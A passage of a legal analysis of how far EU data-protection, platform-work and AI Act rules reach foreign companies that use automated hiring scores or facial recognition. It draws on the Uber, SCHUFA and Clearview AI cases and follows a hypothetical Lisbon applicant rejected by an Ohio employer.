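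Even with the company in its own city, the court had to wait months for an explanation of three decisions, though it could make the company pay for the delay. A Lisbon court would have no such leverage over the Ohio employer if the employer owned nothing in Portugal.

A much larger sanction came from a separate case. In 2020 a French human rights group complained on behalf of Uber drivers to the CNIL, the French data-protection authority. The complaint went to the Dutch authority because Uber's main establishment in the EU is in the Netherlands. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority there leads cross-border cases and consults the others. The French complainants therefore could not choose which regulator led the investigation, whereas the drivers who went to court could choose where to sue.

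The Dutch authority fined Uber B.V. and its American parent €824,990,000 in August 2026, over 1,400 times the penalties of October 2023. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that Uber's systems, with no human involvement, suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. Uber committed the violations between 2018 and 2022 and has since stopped them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

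Uber denies that it ever automated permanent removals. It told Reuters that the fine was disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That figure excludes drivers Uber suspended for suspected fraud. Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 the courts had not given a final decision.

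### The default judgment of 2021

Some accounts confuse these cases with another Amsterdam judgment, which ordered Uber to reinstate drivers. IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says* describes the claimants as five British drivers and one Dutch driver. Uber did not appear in court, so the judge gave a default judgment. The court ruled on 24 February 2021, according to Zwenneblog (2022), but the press did not report it until April.

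The District Court declared that Uber had dismissed the six drivers by solely automated decisions, and annulled those decisions. Uber had to restore the accounts within a week. ITPro's *Uber ordered to reinstate drivers fired by its algorithm* reports a penalty of €5,000 a day, up to €150,000. Uber said it had not known about the case and called the judgment "automatic and not considered".

That criticism is largely fair on the law. A Dutch judge normally grants an uncontested claim unless it seems unlawful or unfounded, so nobody tested whether Uber's staff had reviewed these dismissals. The Court of Appeal's 2023 rulings are much better evidence of how Article 22 works, though they ordered Uber to provide information and did not give anyone a job back.

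### When the score is the decision

Uber both produced the fraud signals and closed the accounts, so the court did not have to choose between two companies. In hiring, the vendor may produce a score that the employer then uses. The Court of Justice ruled on a similar arrangement in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023.

SCHUFA is a private German agency that sells lenders and other businesses scores predicting whether people will pay their debts. In 2018, a woman who had received a negative score asked the agency how it had reached it. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and treated the rest as a commercial secret. She complained to the regulator and then went to court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

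SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision and the agency only helped to prepare it. The court held that the agency makes an automated decision by producing the score if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The court's main reason was that SCHUFA's view would leave a gap. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would have had no duty to explain it because, on that view, it had made no decision. The lender would have had to explain the score without knowing how it was calculated. Companies could have avoided Article 22 by dividing the work between them. Judge Lin had worried about a similar gap in the Workday case.

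Under the ruling, the maker of a score can count as the one who decides, even if the score's user is in another country. On the ordinary view, the Ohio employer made the decision to reject Inês, because it chose the cut-off and did the hiring. Under *SCHUFA*, she could argue that the California vendor decided her case when it scored her, since a score below the cut-off was apparently enough for a rejection. The judgment was about credit, but the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example of an automated decision. If a recruiter in Ohio looked at each file but nearly always followed the score, the employer would probably still be drawing strongly on the score.

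The harder question for Inês is whether the vendor is a controller. SCHUFA decided for its own business what to measure and how, but a hiring vendor often acts as a processor on the employer's instructions, and the employer would then normally remain responsible for the decision. The vendor looks more like a controller if it uses applicants' data for its own purposes, such as to train a model it sells to other customers. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor that starts deciding why and how to process the data counts as a controller for that processing.

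Even then, the GDPR would have to cover the vendor. Suppose it had an office in Dublin that sold its software to European employers. Inês could sue there under Article 79 if the vendor had scored her in the context of that office's activities, but that link would be doubtful because the customer was in Ohio and the job was tied to New York. Her argument would be much stronger if the Dublin staff had helped build the model or handled her application. *SCHUFA* therefore helps most when a company in Europe makes the score and a company elsewhere uses it.

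### Courts for employees who work abroad

The GDPR protects anyone whose data a company processes, so the Uber and Ola drivers did not have to prove that they were employees. Some of them wanted their data to prove that they were. Whether such drivers are employees remains unsettled in the Netherlands. According to Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined in January 2026 to give all Uber drivers employee status.

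Employees have an extra set of EU rules on where to sue. Articles 20 to 23 of Brussels I Recast protect them as the weaker party:

- An employee may sue an employer from a member state either in that state or in the place where, or from where, the employee habitually works.
- If there is no habitual place of work in any one country, the employee may sue where the business that hired them is or was.
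- An employee may use the habitual place of work, or failing that the place of the business that hired them, even against an employer from outside the EU, as long as that place is in a member state.
- The employer may normally sue only in the member state where the employee is domiciled.
- A contract cannot take these options away in advance. The parties may agree on a different court only after the dispute has arisen, unless the agreement gives the employee more courts to choose from.

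If Inês had got the job, worked from Lisbon for two years and then lost it because of a score, she could sue the Ohio employer in Lisbon, even if it had no premises in Portugal and her contract named the courts of New York. In *Markt24* (2021), the Court of Justice applied the employment rules that allow this even to a cleaner who had signed a contract but never received any work. The relevant place was Munich, where her contract said she would work, not Salzburg, where she lived and had signed it. As a rejected applicant, Inês has no employment contract, so she could not easily make the same argument.

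Article 8 of the Rome I regulation determines which law governs an employment contract. The parties may choose a law, but they cannot deprive the employee of the mandatory protections of the law that would apply without that choice. This default law is normally that of the country where, or from where, the employee habitually works. If no such country can be identified, it is the law of the country where the business that hired the employee is located. A court may instead apply another country's law if the contract is more closely connected with that country. If Inês worked in Lisbon under a contract that chose New York law, a Portuguese court would still give her Portugal's mandatory protection against dismissal if it was stronger than New York's.

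These rules suit factory work better than remote work. Under Article 8, working abroad temporarily does not change the country where an employee habitually works, so Inês would keep her Portuguese protection during two months in Madrid. If she moved permanently, Spanish law would probably apply. If her stay fell somewhere between the two, a court would have to decide when Madrid became her habitual place of work, and whether it matters that her employer never agreed to the move.

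*Weber* (2002), an older case on jurisdiction, concerned Herbert Weber, a cook who worked for about six years at installations off the Dutch coast and then for about three months on a floating crane in Danish waters. The Court of Justice said that judges should look at the whole period of employment and usually prefer the place where the employee has worked longest. The latest place can count instead if the parties clearly intended it to become permanent. Under that test, an employee who moved to Spain without telling her employer would have a weak case for using the Spanish courts at first, but a better one as the years passed and the employer continued to pay her there. An employer could reduce the uncertainty by requiring approval for moves, but a contract clause would not outweigh years of actual work in Spain.

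### Work performed in the Union

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, avoids some of these difficulties because its scope depends only on where the work is done. It covers companies that organise platform work performed in the EU, such as a taxi ride in Lisbon or an online task that someone completes there for an American company. It applies wherever the company is established and whatever law would otherwise apply, so Uber would still be covered if it moved its headquarters out of Amsterdam.

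Article 3(1) of the GDPR can protect a driver in London because the company is Dutch, but the directive cannot, because the driver works outside the EU. The driver in Portugal could benefit from both.

The directive would also have made the dispute about the Krakow reviewers easier to resolve. It requires that a human make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, and that the platform give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. Platforms must provide information about systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, which answers Metikoš's objection to the narrow Dutch reading of the GDPR. These rights extend to self-employed people. Member states must also presume that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

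The directive does not help Inês, even though she would have worked in Lisbon. It covers labour platforms, which organise individuals' work for customers who request a service, not ordinary companies that hire remote staff for themselves. If she had applied to drive for Uber in Lisbon, some of the directive's rules on personal data and transparency would have protected her from the start of the selection process.

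Unlike the GDPR, a directive needs national legislation to take full effect, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt it. If a country missed the deadline, drivers there could not enforce the directive directly against Uber, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. They might instead have a claim for compensation against the state.

Where countries have passed national legislation, data-protection authorities enforce the rules on automated systems and can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum. Platforms that employ their workers must also declare the work to authorities in the country where it is done, which should make the platforms easier to find. But a platform with no office or money in the EU could ignore a fine much more easily than Uber can. Before the directive was adopted, James Farrar, the ADCU's general secretary, warned that it would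 be a "pointless paper tiger" unless governments took enforcement seriously.

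## The EU AI Act's test of where an output is used

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems much as older EU laws regulate machinery or toys. A company's duties depend mainly on its role. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. In Inês's case, the California vendor is the provider and the Ohio employer is the deployer. The Act can cover them even if neither has an office in the EU, when the system's output "is used in the Union". The Act does not define what counts as using an output, or where that use takes place.

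### Who the Act covers

Article 2(1) lists the people and companies to which the Act applies. The 2026 amendments did not change the list, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*.

Limb (a) covers providers that place an AI system on the EU market or put it into service in the EU, wherever they are established. Placing a system on the market means making it available there for the first time. A provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a deployer for first use or starts using the system itself. If the California vendor sold its screening software to an employer in Madrid, limb (a) would cover the vendor even if the software still ran in Virginia.

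Limb (b) covers deployers established or located in the EU, wherever the people they assess live. A Lisbon employer that screens applicants from Brazil therefore has the same duties as one that screens local applicants.

Limb (c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the AI system's output is used inside it. Outputs include predictions, recommendations and decisions, so both Inês's score and her rejection count. Bartylla points out in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* that this limb applies to AI systems and not to general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products. If the vendor had built its software on another company's model, limb (c) would not cover that company merely for supplying the model.

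Limbs (d) to (f) cover importers, distributors, manufacturers that sell AI as part of their own products, and the EU representatives of foreign providers.

Limb (g) covers "affected persons that are located in the Union", such as Inês, but Bartylla argues that it does not bring any foreign company within the Act. The European Parliament introduced the limb and limited it to people affected by systems placed on the market or put into service in the EU. The final text omits that condition, but he finds no evidence that the policy changed. Unlike limbs (a) and (c), limb (g) also does not mention companies in other countries. He is probably right, because legislators would hardly have needed a test of where the output is used if an affected person in Lisbon were enough.

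Yusifli (2024), in *The 'Bouncing Ball' Effect of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, reads limb (g) as limiting the Act's protection of workers to those in the EU. But she adds that workers elsewhere might benefit if their company has a presence in the EU, because the Act gives "any natural or legal person" the right to complain and "any affected person" the right to an explanation.

### The purpose in Recital 22

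Recital 22, in the Act's preamble, explains limb (c) with an example. A company in the EU sends data to a contractor abroad, the contractor runs an AI system there, and only the results come back. Without limb (c), the contractor could avoid the Act because it had never supplied a system in the EU. Limb (c) is meant to prevent this circumvention and to protect people in the EU.

Bartylla calls this arrangement "AI-outsourcing". He uses "AI-offshoring" for cases where the company that wants the output runs the system itself in another country. One of his examples is a foreign business whose headquarters assesses applicants for a job in the EU. Inês's case is closer to offshoring. Nobody moved a European hiring process to Ohio to escape European law, so she has to rely mainly on the recital's second aim.

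The recital is also narrower than the article, because it refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", while limb (c) requires only that the output is used there. According to Bartylla, the Parliament had proposed putting intention in an article, and negotiators moved it to the recital in the final talks. The Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret unclear provisions but does not let them override the wording of an article. How much "intended" matters therefore depends on whether "used" is unclear enough for the Court to interpret it using the recital.

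The Act's definitions make limb (c) harder to interpret. A provider is anyone who places a system on the market or puts it into service, and the Act defines both terms by reference to the EU. Read literally, these definitions exclude a vendor that sells only to American customers, so limb (c) would add almost no providers to those limb (a) already covers. A court would probably avoid a reading that gave part of the limb little or no effect.

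### Where somebody uses an output

The Ohio employer would argue that an output is used where somebody acts on it. This fits the ordinary meaning of "used", since the recruiter who reads a ranking is the person using it. It also fits the recital's example, in which the company that receives the results is in the EU. Bartylla accepts this reading for systems that control physical surroundings. If software regulates the temperature of a server farm outside the EU, its output is used at the server farm, even if a failure would harm users in Europe.

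He does not extend that reading to decisions about people, where it works badly. An employer could avoid the Act by keeping its recruiters abroad, and when no recruiter is involved, it is unclear who acts on the score, or where.

On another reading, an output is used where it affects someone. Yusifli comes close to this view when she concludes that foreign employers must comply if they use high-risk systems to monitor or evaluate "EU workers". The best argument for this reading is the recital's aim of protecting people in the EU, which would largely fail if a foreign headquarters could score them without following the Act. Bartylla finds the reading intuitive but would use it only as a last resort, for matters that other EU laws do not address, such as AI in arbitration. He argues that if the place of the affected person always decided the question, limb (g) would become the separate trigger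 that the Parliament had not wanted.

Bartylla would instead look to other EU laws for most decisions about people. Under his test, if one of those laws already deals with essentially the same risks, an output is used in the EU only when that law covers the activity. For hiring, the relevant laws would be the GDPR and EU discrimination law. He points out that the GDPR does not cover every foreign company that handles a European's data, and that EU banking law leaves out some services when the customer contacted the company first. In each case legislators weighed protection against cross-border business, and he sees no sign that the AI Act was meant to change that balance. His test would also make it easier for companies to predict their duties. But Article 2(1) does not refer to these other laws, so a court would have to read a good deal into the word "used".

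### Intended, foreseeable and accidental use

However one decides where an output is used, there is a separate question of whether the company must have intended or foreseen that use. Hickman and Harper, in *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope*, written shortly before the Act's publication, conclude that a literal reading of limb (c) requires neither. They imagine a British design company that uses an AI image generator to make a logo for a customer in Morocco. The customer later opens an office in France and uses the logo there. On this reading, the designer is then a deployer whose output is used in the EU, even though it knew nothing about the French office. A contract prohibiting use in the EU would not help the designer if the customer broke it.

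Hickman and Harper do not welcome this result, and it is a good reason to give some weight to the word "intended" in the recital. Otherwise, a company could come under the Act because of something a stranger did.

Bartylla expects intention to make little practical difference for deployers. He thinks knowing that the output is being used in the EU should be enough, and that most deployers would know. Providers, by contrast, often have no interest in what customers do with the output, yet they bear most of the duties. He would excuse a provider that had done everything reasonable to prevent use in the EU, for example by building warnings into the system. He bases this on the principle of proportionality in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

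The European Commission, the EU's executive, addressed accidental use in its July 2026 *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*. The guidelines concern chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content, but they also interpret limb (c). Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a company should not come under the Act merely because somebody further down the line used the output in the EU by chance, without permission or in a way the company could not have foreseen. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* notes that the national regulator still has to assess the facts. The British designer would probably fall outside the Act.

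The Commission is stricter about deepfakes. According to Faegre Drinker, posting one on the open internet may be enough for the Act to apply, even if nobody aimed it at the EU. This suggests that foreseeable use alone can bring a company under the Act.

The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final word (William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026)). When the Commission approved the text on 20 July, it said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages (European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026)). By November, the Commission described them as adopted on its website and offered translations there.

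Guidance on hiring is less advanced. The general principles in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) mention Article 2 only in a footnote. The Commission plans further guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers and on how companies in a supply chain share them.

### Inês and the Ohio employer

Suppose the Act's hiring rules were in force when the Ohio employer rejected Inês for a job she would have done from Lisbon. Limb (b) would not cover an employer with no presence in the EU, so she would have to rely on limb (c). If the vendor also sold the same software in the EU, it might come under limb (a) and would then have to make that product comply regardless of what happened to her.

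The employer would say that it used the ranking in Ohio to fill a New York job. Inês would answer that the ranking helped determine whether somebody would work in Portugal. But with a remote job, the employer does not know where the work will be done until it has chosen somebody. Whether the Act applies cannot sensibly depend on who gets the job, because the employer has to comply before it scores anyone.

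It makes more sense to ask whether the employer had agreed to consider people who would work from Portugal. If it had, an effect there was foreseeable, and the 50 Portuguese applications were hardly incidental. Inês would then have a fairly good argument against the employer, if the court accepted that an output can be used where it takes effect. Bartylla's approach would first require her to show that the GDPR or EU discrimination law covered the employer. Her argument against the vendor is weaker if the vendor sold only to American companies and had no reason to expect European applicants. But the vendor could hardly claim it had no reason to expect them if its own form let applicants choose Portugal as their country.

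### A Lisbon employer that buys rankings

If an employer in Lisbon buys its rankings from the California vendor, the output is used in the EU under every reading of the test, because the employer acts on it there, both companies intend this, and many of the applicants presumably live nearby. The dispute is about which role each company has under the Act.

If the employer logs in to the vendor's software, enters the job requirements and chooses a cut-off, it is using the system under its own authority, so it is a deployer under limb (b), and the vendor has supplied a system in the EU under limb (a). If the employer only sends CVs to California and receives a list of names, the vendor is arguably both provider and deployer, and limb (c) covers it. Recital 22 describes this arrangement. Bartylla's proposed test for such cases is whether supplying the system itself to the Lisbon employer would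 have counted as placing it on the EU market, as it would here.

The second arrangement could leave applicants worse off. If the Lisbon employer is not a deployer, it could argue that the Act does not require it to explain a rejection, even though it made the final choice. The Court of Justice closed a similar gap in the GDPR in *SCHUFA* by treating the maker of a score as a decision-maker. A court could close this gap by holding that an employer that commissions rankings for its own vacancies is using the system, even if someone else operates it.

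### A US employer that monitors staff in Portugal

A US employer that uses monitoring software and has a branch in Lisbon would probably come under limb (b), because it has a place of establishment in the EU. Without the branch, it could come only under limb (c). The employer knows where its staff are, so any use of the software's output in the EU would not be accidental.

Yusifli considers such employers covered. The employer might reply that the performance scores are used in the United States, where its managers read them and decide whom to promote or dismiss. That argument is weaker if the software also sends instructions to staff. When it assigns a task to someone in Porto, that person acts on the output in Portugal, so the Act would apply even on the employer's reading. Bartylla's approach would probably lead to the same result, since the GDPR covers foreign companies that monitor people's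 behaviour in the EU.

Since February 2025 the Act has banned the use of AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 2(11) also lets Portugal keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better than the Act does.

### Why hiring systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that legislators considered a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. These uses include recruiting and selecting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring performance. A poor hiring system can keep someone out of work without their knowing why.

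Under the GDPR and California's privacy rules, real human review can take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions. But in its draft guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission explains that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it cannot by itself stop the system from being high-risk. A recruiter in Ohio who read every file would not change whether the vendor's software is high-risk. Angene (2026) writes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that an employer's tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a decision, even when a person makes that decision.

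The Act exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. Software that scores applicants on their personal characteristics is unlikely to qualify. The European Commission would also assess connected systems as a whole, so a vendor could not avoid the rules by splitting the scoring among several modules.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider gives it. According to the European Commission, a general chatbot may be high-risk if its provider markets it for almost any task without consistently excluding hiring. An employer that turns a system sold for other purposes into a hiring tool can itself become the provider. If the Ohio employer did this, it would have the provider's heavier duties.

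According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documents and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also meet standards of accuracy and security and keep checking the system after its release. For hiring software, the provider normally assesses its own compliance, whereas New York City requires an independent auditor. The provider must also register the system in an EU database.

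Deployers have fewer duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and must tell applicants when one is helping to decide about them. An applicant significantly affected by the decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's part in it. Inês would have this right if the Act covered the employer, although she has no right to New York City's notice.

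### A representative in the EU

Article 22 requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they make a high-risk system available on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has done the required paperwork, keeps the documents for ten years and cooperates with the authorities. It must end the arrangement if the provider breaks its duties (Yusifli). Regulators can address the representative instead of the provider, but the representative is generally not liable for the provider's fines.

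The California vendor would need a representative to sell its software to the Lisbon employer. It might not need one in Inês's case, because if it supplied the system only in Ohio and came under the Act solely through limb (c), it arguably never made the system available on the EU market. Deployers do not have to appoint a representative. There may therefore be no local contact in the EU when only a foreign company's output reaches it.

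### When the hiring duties begin

The duties on hiring systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force. It eased the Act's introduction, partly because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* now give 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the uses in Annex III. If Inês received her rejection in December 2026, she could not rely on these duties, whatever "used in the Union" means.

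Some older systems will remain exempt after that date unless their design changes significantly. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* applies the exemption to systems in use before 2 December 2027, while the European Commission gives the original date of 2 August 2026. A product that a vendor launches between the two dates could be exempt only if the later date applies.

The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. If the vendor had interviewed Inês with a chatbot, it would have had to design the chatbot so that she knew it was AI. An application form and an automatic rejection email do not trigger that duty, because the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* limits it to systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange.

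### The largest possible fine

For breaches of the main duties on providers and deployers, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. If the California vendor has a turnover of €200 million, its maximum fine is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover.

For small and medium-sized companies, the Act uses the lower of the two figures, which here would be €6 million. The EU defines these companies as having fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. A company with a turnover of €200 million will usually be too large, but it could still qualify if it has few staff and assets. The 2026 amendments extended several concessions to "small mid-caps", the next size of company, and the European Commission says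 authorities can take proportionality into account for both groups.

The maximum fine does not depend on where the company is, but a Portuguese regulator would find it much easier to collect from the Lisbon employer than from the Ohio one.

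## Clearview AI, DeepSeek and enforcement against companies abroad

The GDPR has covered some companies with no office in Europe since it took effect in 2018, so regulators have had time to learn what an order against such a company achieves. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has ignored European fines of roughly €100 million. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, told Italy's data-protection authority that European law did not apply to it, but withdrew its app from the Italian app stores anyway. In both cases the authorities relied on Article 3(2), the provision Inês would also need.

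### Offering services and monitoring behaviour

Article 3(2) covers a controller or processor outside the Union if its processing relates to offering goods or services, free or paid, to people "who are in the Union", or to monitoring their behaviour there.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national authorities coordinate their work, explains both tests in *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR (Article 3)*. The person must be in the Union when the company makes the offer or does the monitoring, but their presence alone does not make the GDPR apply. An American tourist who downloads a news app in Europe has no rights under the GDPR against its American publisher if the app is only for the American market.

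An offer counts only if the company meant to make it to people in the Union. A website that Europeans can open does not prove this intent. Advertising in a member state, prices in euros or delivery there would be better evidence. In one of the EDPB's examples, the GDPR covers a Turkish website that sells photo albums in English, French, Dutch and German, takes euros and delivers to France, Germany and the Benelux countries.

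The monitoring test does not mention intention, although the EDPB thinks the word "monitoring" implies a specific purpose for collecting and reusing data about behaviour. The EDPB's examples of monitoring include security cameras, tracking through cookies, and an American consultancy that follows shoppers' movements in a French shopping centre using their phones' Wi-Fi signals.

A company with no establishment in the Union also cannot use the one-stop shop, which put the Dutch authority in charge of the Uber investigation. Any national authority may act against such a company separately, which is how several of them came to fine Clearview.

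### Whether a job offer counts as a service

The EDPB does not discuss a foreign employer that recruits in Europe, but three of its examples come close. In one, an American company reimburses its staff for a business trip to France, Belgium and the Netherlands. In another, a company in Monaco pays employees who live in France and Italy. The EDPB concludes that neither company is offering its staff a service, because these payments are part of human resources management. Both examples concern existing employees, but the reasoning also fits a job offer, since an employer who offers to pay for work looks more like a customer than a supplier.

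In the third example, a Swiss university selects students for a master's degree through an online platform where they upload a CV and cover letter, much as Inês did. Education is a service, so the question is whether the university targets people in the Union. The EDPB thinks it doesn't, because the degree is open to anyone with a bachelor's degree and enough German and English, the university does not advertise it specifically to students in the EU, and it takes payment only in Swiss francs. Its summer courses are covered because it advertises them at German and Austrian universities.

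Inês would probably fail on both points. A job is not obviously a service, and the Ohio employer advertised one remote job to everybody. The 50 applications from Portugal show only that people there found the advertisement. If the employer had paid for advertisements in Portugal or quoted the salary in euros, she could show targeting, but she would still have to explain what service it was offering her. She might argue that the careers page is itself a service, but that argument would work better against a job board, which finds vacancies for its users, than against an employer taking applications for its own jobs.

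The monitoring test is a little more promising. The GDPR's preamble refers to tracking people on the internet, including later profiling them to make decisions about them. The vendor did profile Inês, but from a CV she had written and submitted herself, and the EDPB does not treat every online analysis of personal data as monitoring. Her case would be much stronger if the software had searched her social media accounts or recorded her behaviour during an online test at home in Lisbon.

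On the current facts, the GDPR probably does not cover her rejection, so she cannot use Article 22. If Bartylla is right about the AI Act, EU discrimination law would be her only way to show that the vendor's output was used in the Union.

### A database of faces

Clearview's programs copy photographs of faces from public web pages, along with details such as the page's address, the caption and the name on a social media profile. An algorithm turns each face into a list of numbers, and the system stores similar faces close together. A customer, usually a police or security agency, uploads a picture and receives up to 120 similar faces with links to their sources. The database held more than 20 billion images in October 2022 and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day, according to the Upper Tribunal's decision in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025).

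In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7,552,800 and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had. Clearview, a Delaware company, had no corporate presence in the UK. A few British clients had made 721 searches while trying the service between June 2019 and March 2020, but by the time of the fine its customers were in the United States and countries such as Brazil, Mexico and Panama. Its remaining link with the UK was the faces of UK residents in its database.

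Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the Commissioner had no power to issue the fine or the order. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the judges thought Clearview was within the law's territorial scope but outside its material scope (the kinds of activity it covers). The GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and Clearview's customers were foreign governments engaged in policing and national security.

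The Upper Tribunal reversed this decision on 6 October 2025. It read the exclusion as covering only activities that the EU's member states had kept under their own control, not a private company's sale of searches to foreign police. Clearview had also relied on comity, the respect that countries owe one another's governments. According to Clifford Chance's *The reach of GDPR and the breadth of behavioural monitoring* (2025), the tribunal did not think comity generally gives immunity to a private company that supplies a state on commercial terms, even for national security work.

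### Monitoring by a company's customers

The Upper Tribunal rejected Clearview's other defence, that it only matched faces and that the police, if anyone, monitored people's behaviour afterwards with the results. The tribunal considered that Clearview was itself monitoring people. It compared the database to a security camera in a hotel lobby. The recording is monitoring even if nobody watches it, because the hotel makes it so that someone can. Similarly, before any customer runs a search, Clearview's pictures can show where people work, what they do in their free time and whether they have children.

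Clearview answered that it arranged the pictures by face, not by behaviour. The judges thought this made the database more suitable for monitoring, since following someone's behaviour requires knowing who they are.

The judges also held that Clearview would be covered even if only its customers did the monitoring. Article 3(2) requires the processing to be "related to" monitoring, which in ordinary English means connected to it. If the legislators had wanted to cover only the company doing the monitoring, they could have left those words out. The judges found support in an EDPB example in which an American company offers a health app in Europe and a separate cloud company stores the app's data in the United States. The GDPR covers that storage because it relates to the app company's monitoring.

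Clearview objected that a cloud company follows its customer's instructions, whereas Clearview was an independent controller and could not know what the police did with its results. The tribunal accepted this difference but did not think it mattered, because the database was so closely connected to the customers' monitoring. Clearview's barrister had conceded that the company would be in "grave difficulty" if the ordinary meaning of the words decided the case. She argued that courts should read laws with effects abroad as narrowly as the language allows. The tribunal replied that Article 3(2)(b) expressly applies to companies abroad, so a strained reading would defeat its purpose.

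This is convincing as a reading of the text, but it leaves open how close the connection must be. A broker that sells lists of names and addresses, for example, has some connection with whatever its buyers do next. Clearview was an easier case because it marketed its service as a way to learn about individuals. The ruling could matter in hiring if a vendor abroad compiled profiles of people in Europe from the web and sold them to recruiters who monitored possible candidates. It does little for Inês because her data came from a single application.

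### The appeal of October 2026

The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal on 19 December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal listed a three-day hearing from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three questions:

- Does Clearview itself monitor the behaviour of people in the UK?
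- If not, does its processing relate to monitoring by its customers?
- If it does, is that processing still outside the law because the customers are foreign states?

Rijo takes this account from the written argument of Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the regulator in the case. The group argues that a "yes" to the first question would end the appeal, because Clearview does not claim any state's immunity for its own activities.

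The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December 2026. If the Commissioner wins, the judgment will establish only that the Commissioner had the power to act. The First-tier Tribunal will still have to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was right, more than four years after the Commissioner imposed it.

The order to delete data may matter more to Clearview than the fine. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that such an order could end its business. Clearview has shown that it can partly exclude a place. After a settlement in Illinois in May 2022, it blocked searches of photographs taken there and stopped analysing images whose data or web address pointed to the state. But it estimated that only about 2% of its images carried location data. A photograph of a Londoner on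 an American website may contain nothing to connect it with the UK, so Clearview could remove many British pictures and still be unable to remove everyone who lives in Britain.

### Fines in five countries

Four authorities in the EU have also fined Clearview. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb says the company ignored their decisions and did not challenge them. The table shows the position as noyb described it in October 2025.

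| Country | Date of decision | Amount | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | No |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7,552,800 (about €9 million) | Under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | No |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying | No |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | No |

Since noyb campaigns against Clearview, it is not a neutral source, but no authority appears to have announced a payment.

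Claimants in the United States have done better. In March 2025 a federal judge in Illinois approved a settlement of privacy claims that promised the claimants a 23% stake in Clearview, because the company did not have enough cash to pay them. The stake was then worth about $52 million. Even a European regulator with full access to American courts might therefore have struggled to collect €100 million.

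### Why other countries' courts do not collect fines

To collect from a company whose assets are all abroad, a regulator needs help from a court in a country where those assets are held. Clearview's are in the United States, where courts have refused such requests for two centuries. Chief Justice Marshall wrote in *The Antelope* (1825) that no country's courts execute the penal laws of another.

The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) that a law is penal in this sense if its purpose is to punish an offence against the public rather than to give the person harmed a remedy. A GDPR fine goes to the state and is meant to punish and deter, so it almost certainly counts as penal. The uniform statute under which New York and many other states recognise foreign money judgments also excludes "a fine or other penalty".

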